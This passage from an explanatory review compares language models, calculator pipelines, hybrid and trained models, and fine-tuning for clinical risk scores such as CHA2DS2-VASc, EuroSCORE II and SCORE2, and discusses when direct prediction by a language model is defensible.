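Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested the same division of labour on real German hospital documents in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*. They used discharge letters for 179 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and longer files for 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the documents, and a third settled disagreements. The six language models tested included GPT-5.2 and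 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three scores to calculate were CHA₂DS₂-VASc for stroke risk, HAS-BLED for bleeding risk, and EuroSCORE II for the risk of dying after heart surgery. The first two are sums of a few points. EuroSCORE II comes from a logistic regression, so it needs coefficients and an exponential, much as SCORE2 does.

| Source of the score | Agreement with the experts' risk groups | Typical error |
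|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Extraction guided by retrieved papers, then a program | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Extraction guided by experts' instructions, then a program | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| The patients' own doctors | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance. The typical error is only a rough guide because it averages errors in points with errors in percentages.

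Language models working alone often got the arithmetic of EuroSCORE II wrong. For five of the six models, the stated total matched the components in the same answer in at most 16% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sixth, did much better, but a fair share of its totals still didn't match their components. For CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which requires only addition, all six models were consistent more than 97% of the time.

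The models also used the wrong definitions. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if the systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg, but the models often gave it to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. A calculator can't correct this kind of error, because the "yes" it receives fits the ordinary medical meaning of hypertension but not the score's definition.

Both pipelines in the table ended with the same kind of program, so most of the gap between 0.39 and 0.78 must come from the extraction instructions. Cardiologists had written a separate prompt for each component, with its exact definition and advice on indirect evidence. One prompt told the model to infer diabetes from the latest HbA1c even if the letter never mentioned the disease. Supplying relevant publications was no substitute for these prompts. The prompts may suit the writing habits of the one hospital where the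 group tested them.

Roeschl and colleagues took the doctors' scores from routine paperwork, where a doctor may have copied an old score from an earlier letter. The doctors' poor performance therefore reflects everyday practice, not what they can do when they try. Their errors still had consequences, because among 142 patients with a doctor's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, the pipeline correctly identified 11 who had an indication for blood thinners that their doctors' scores had missed. Both the pipeline and the doctors missed two others.

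For the invented man, a program should do the SCORE2 arithmetic, and the extraction prompt should define each field. For example, it should specify whether someone who stopped smoking last month counts as a "current smoker". The program should keep the words from the note beside each extracted value, so that a doctor can check "current smoker" against "15 a day" in a few seconds.

Language models that can write and run code may soon solve the arithmetic problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that some models need less help than others. The code would still be acting as a calculator, though, and using one program that somebody has checked is clearly better than having the model write a new one for each patient.

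### Replacing the calculator with a trained model

Both studies tested whether a system reproduces a score, and neither followed the patients' outcomes. Even if a system extracts every input perfectly, a risk calculated with SCORE2 will have all of SCORE2's errors, including its tendency to overpredict events in UK Biobank. If a hospital has outcomes for its own patients, a model trained on that data can replace the calculator.

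Bateni and Abdolali built such a hybrid for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters extracts the values from a written case, and a program marks any impossible value, such as a temperature above 42 °C, as missing. An XGBoost model trained on 580 children from Regensburg then estimates the probability of appendicitis.

| | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
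|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| Hybrid with the same Llama | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |

In Regensburg, the hybrid was better than every language model that had a useful balance of missed cases and false alarms. In Düsseldorf, where XGBoost had no training data, the hybrid missed far fewer cases than GPT-5.5 but raised false alarms for 61% of the healthy children. Its AUROC fell from 0.982 in Regensburg to 0.804 in Düsseldorf. Its predictions in Düsseldorf were also too extreme, which is common when a model is used at a new hospital.

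Reordering the text changed many of the language models' answers but affected the hybrid less. On the reordered Düsseldorf cases, the hybrid's accuracy was 76.4%, lower than that of GPT-5.5 and o3-pro and the same as answering "appendicitis" for every child. The comparison depends partly on the threshold. XGBoost gives a graded score, so a hospital could raise the cut-off and accept more missed cases, whereas the language models answered only yes or no.

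Two details weaken the evidence. The extracted fields include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives with stomach pain. If XGBoost used it, some of the hybrid's accuracy comes from information that doctors would not have at that point. The hybrid's four counts for Düsseldorf are also identical to those the paper reports for LightGBM, a different algorithm, on the original table. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

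### Why comparisons with trained models disagree

In published comparisons with trained models, language models range from losing badly to winning narrowly. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could predict which patients would leave hospital within 24 hours and which emergency patients would go to intensive care within 24 hours. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 generative language models with 11 conventional models on tasks that included predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-IV records. The table gives AUROCs.

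| Prediction | Language model | Trained model | Records for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4: 0.629 | 0.847 | Dataset of 28,880 |
| Intensive care (Brown and colleagues) | GPT-4: 0.602 | 0.894 | Dataset of 393,576 |
| Death (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-5: 0.813 | 0.943 | 8,750 patients |
| Death (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-4o with in-context learning: 0.860 | 0.800 | Ten examples |

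GPT-3.5 was close to chance on both of Brown's tasks, with AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.517. Giving GPT-4 five similar past patients raised its AUROCs only to 0.638 and 0.610. The models Brown tested are old, but the inputs also explain much of the gap.

For the discharge question, the group used 15 features from the hospital's audit log, which records what staff do in the electronic record. A trained model can learn that certain activity tends to precede a discharge, but a language model has almost no knowledge of this because little of its training text covers it. The group had also chosen those features by how much they helped a gradient-boosting model, and the same kind of model then performed best. They wrote missing numbers as −1, which works for a decision tree but reads as an impossible blood pressure in a prompt.

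Brown and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. On the intensive-care task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.06, GPT-4 scored 0.219 and the trained model scored 0.042. GPT-3.5's low score probably reflects only how few patients went to intensive care.

ClinicRealm suggests that the amount of training data matters most. The best model trained on 8,750 patients was far ahead of GPT-5, but the best model trained on ten examples was behind GPT-4o with in-context learning, which normally means that the prompt includes solved cases. Without in-context learning, GPT-4o's AUROC was only 0.762. The test set had 17 deaths among 200 patients, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The trained model's large lead over GPT-5 is therefore convincing, but GPT-4o's small lead could easily be chance. The task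 was also easier than a real prediction, because the records covered the whole hospital stay up to discharge or death.

*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) provides better evidence about small samples. Its three datasets were published after the language models' training data ended, so memorisation can't explain the results. The outcomes were death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the type of acute leukaemia. Bigan and Dufour put 10, 20 or 50 cases with known outcomes in the prompts for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, trained five conventional methods on the same cases, and tested all of them on 400 other patients.

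With 10 cases, the language models' AUROCs were between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods reached with 50. The language models' advantage was statistically significant with 10 or 20 cases for sepsis and stomach cancer, and with 10 for leukaemia. Conventional methods also depended much more on which 10 patients were in the training set.

The language models' advantage came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the field names with codes, standardised the values and called the outcomes 0 and 1, the language models did no better than the conventional methods. Removing only the units made no difference, perhaps because the solved cases showed what range of values to expect. The language models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and needed recalibration. This worked reasonably well on average, but the results varied a lot between small training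 sets.

Newer language models have narrowed the gap with trained models on short, readable records. For deaths after brain haemorrhage, GPT-5.3's AUROC was within 0.04 of XGBoost's. Simple methods are still hard to beat where records hold thousands of coded events. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) trained conventional models on counts of how often each of 388 diagnosis and drug categories appeared in a patient's record, in the past year and before it. It compared them with a pipeline in which a language model summarised the record and a trained text classifier made the prediction from the summary.

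The counts had the higher AUROC on five of eight predictions, including readmission and pancreatic cancer, and the summaries on three. With a later prediction date for each patient, and one task dropped because its outcome was too rare, the counts did best on four of seven tasks, the summaries on two, and a third method on one. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that counting remains a strong baseline. A hospital that has outcome data should try counting before building anything with a language model.

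### Fine-tuning on written-out records

Fine-tuning combines the two approaches, because the language model learns from outcomes and can still read text. The most thorough example for cardiovascular risk is AdaCVD, which Lübeck and colleagues trained on UK Biobank. They wrote each participant's data as a list ("Gender: Male; Age: 41 years"), asked whether the person would have a major cardiovascular event within ten years, and adjusted a small part of the weights of Mistral-7B until its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" fitted the recorded outcomes.

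With the usual risk factors, AdaCVD had an AUROC of 0.738, the same as gradient-boosted trees trained on the same data. The PREVENT calculator, with no training on UK Biobank, had 0.727. Training on about 467,000 people therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.01 over a published equation. Adding everything else known about the participants, including lifestyle, medical history and genetic scores, raised AdaCVD's AUROC to 0.774. Its risk percentages were well calibrated.

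The reason to choose AdaCVD over trees would be its flexible input, and there the results are mixed:

- **Missing fields.** A version that had always seen complete records got noticeably worse when the researchers left out groups of fields. They then trained it further on records with random parts removed, and it came close to separate models built for each set of fields. But random gaps can't prepare a model for informative missingness. Trees such as XGBoost can also accept missing values, so this flexibility isn't unique to language models.
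- **Free text.** On generated case summaries, AdaCVD had an AUROC of 0.685 without any further training and 0.697 after ten examples. Training a model from scratch on the summaries took over 1,000 examples to reach the same level. The drop from 0.738 comes partly from the summaries, some of which replaced an exact body mass index with "obese". They were also written by a language model, so the result may not carry over to doctors' notes.
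- **A different population.** On participants in the original Framingham study, AdaCVD had 0.687 at once and 0.693 after training on 1,500 of them. That only matched the old Framingham score.

Fine-tuning makes sense for an institution with hundreds of thousands of records and a lot of useful text. For the invented man's eight values, PREVENT already gives a risk estimate without the expense of fine-tuning.

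### When to ask the language model directly

Direct prediction by a language model is most defensible where there is no validated score and no training data. A hospital that starts offering a new operation has no equation for predicting its complications, and a rare disease may never have enough patients to build one. The alternative is then a doctor's unaided guess, which is a much weaker alternative than XGBoost. If outcomes are known for ten or twenty patients, Bigan and Dufour's results favour including them in the prompt.

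A new disease is the usual example of a case where language models have the advantage, but that advantage may not last long. In ClinicRealm's dataset of the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, a conventional model trained on only ten examples predicted death with an AUROC of 0.994, which left language models almost no room to do better. An epidemic produces ten outcomes within weeks. However, these records ran to the end of the stay, so predicting death at admission would have been harder.

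Direct prediction can also use information that calculators have no field for. "Sleeps on three pillows" suggests heart failure to any doctor, and probably to a good language model. Chan and Kwek point out that members of the public rarely have the numbers that calculators need and can only describe themselves. Framingham has a version that uses body mass index instead of cholesterol, but it still requires blood pressure. For someone who doesn't know theirs, a rough answer with a recommendation to get it measured is more useful than a precise percentage.

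A percentage that comes directly from a language model is hard to audit. If SCORE2 gives the invented man 10.1%, a doctor can recompute it and see how much smoking adds. If a language model gives him 10%, its written explanation may not describe how it arrived at the figure. Direct prediction is also much less appealing once a clinic has the patient outcomes needed to correct it.

The language model can extract the standard fields for the calculator and separately list anything in the note that the calculator ignores, in the original wording, so the doctor can decide how much weight to give it. European guidance already takes a similar approach to risk factors outside SCORE2.

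Imrie and colleagues show how a language model can use a calculator in conversation. They connected a model to QRISK3, the paper describing it, and the British national guideline. When a user asks what would happen if one value changed, the model runs QRISK3 again with the new value. If the model used SCORE2 instead, asking about quitting smoking would change the invented man's estimate from 10.1% to 6.5%, however he phrased the question.

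The patient's record has every field SCORE2 needs, he is within its age range, and he has none of the conditions that rule it out, so the calculator should produce his number. If he had diabetes, the clinic should use the version for people with diabetes rather than ask a language model to adjust the figure. If the question were his chance of dying in hospital after a heart attack, a hospital with enough past patients could train its own model. A clinic could rarely do this for ten-year risk, because if it began collecting outcomes today, it would not have its first complete set until 2036.
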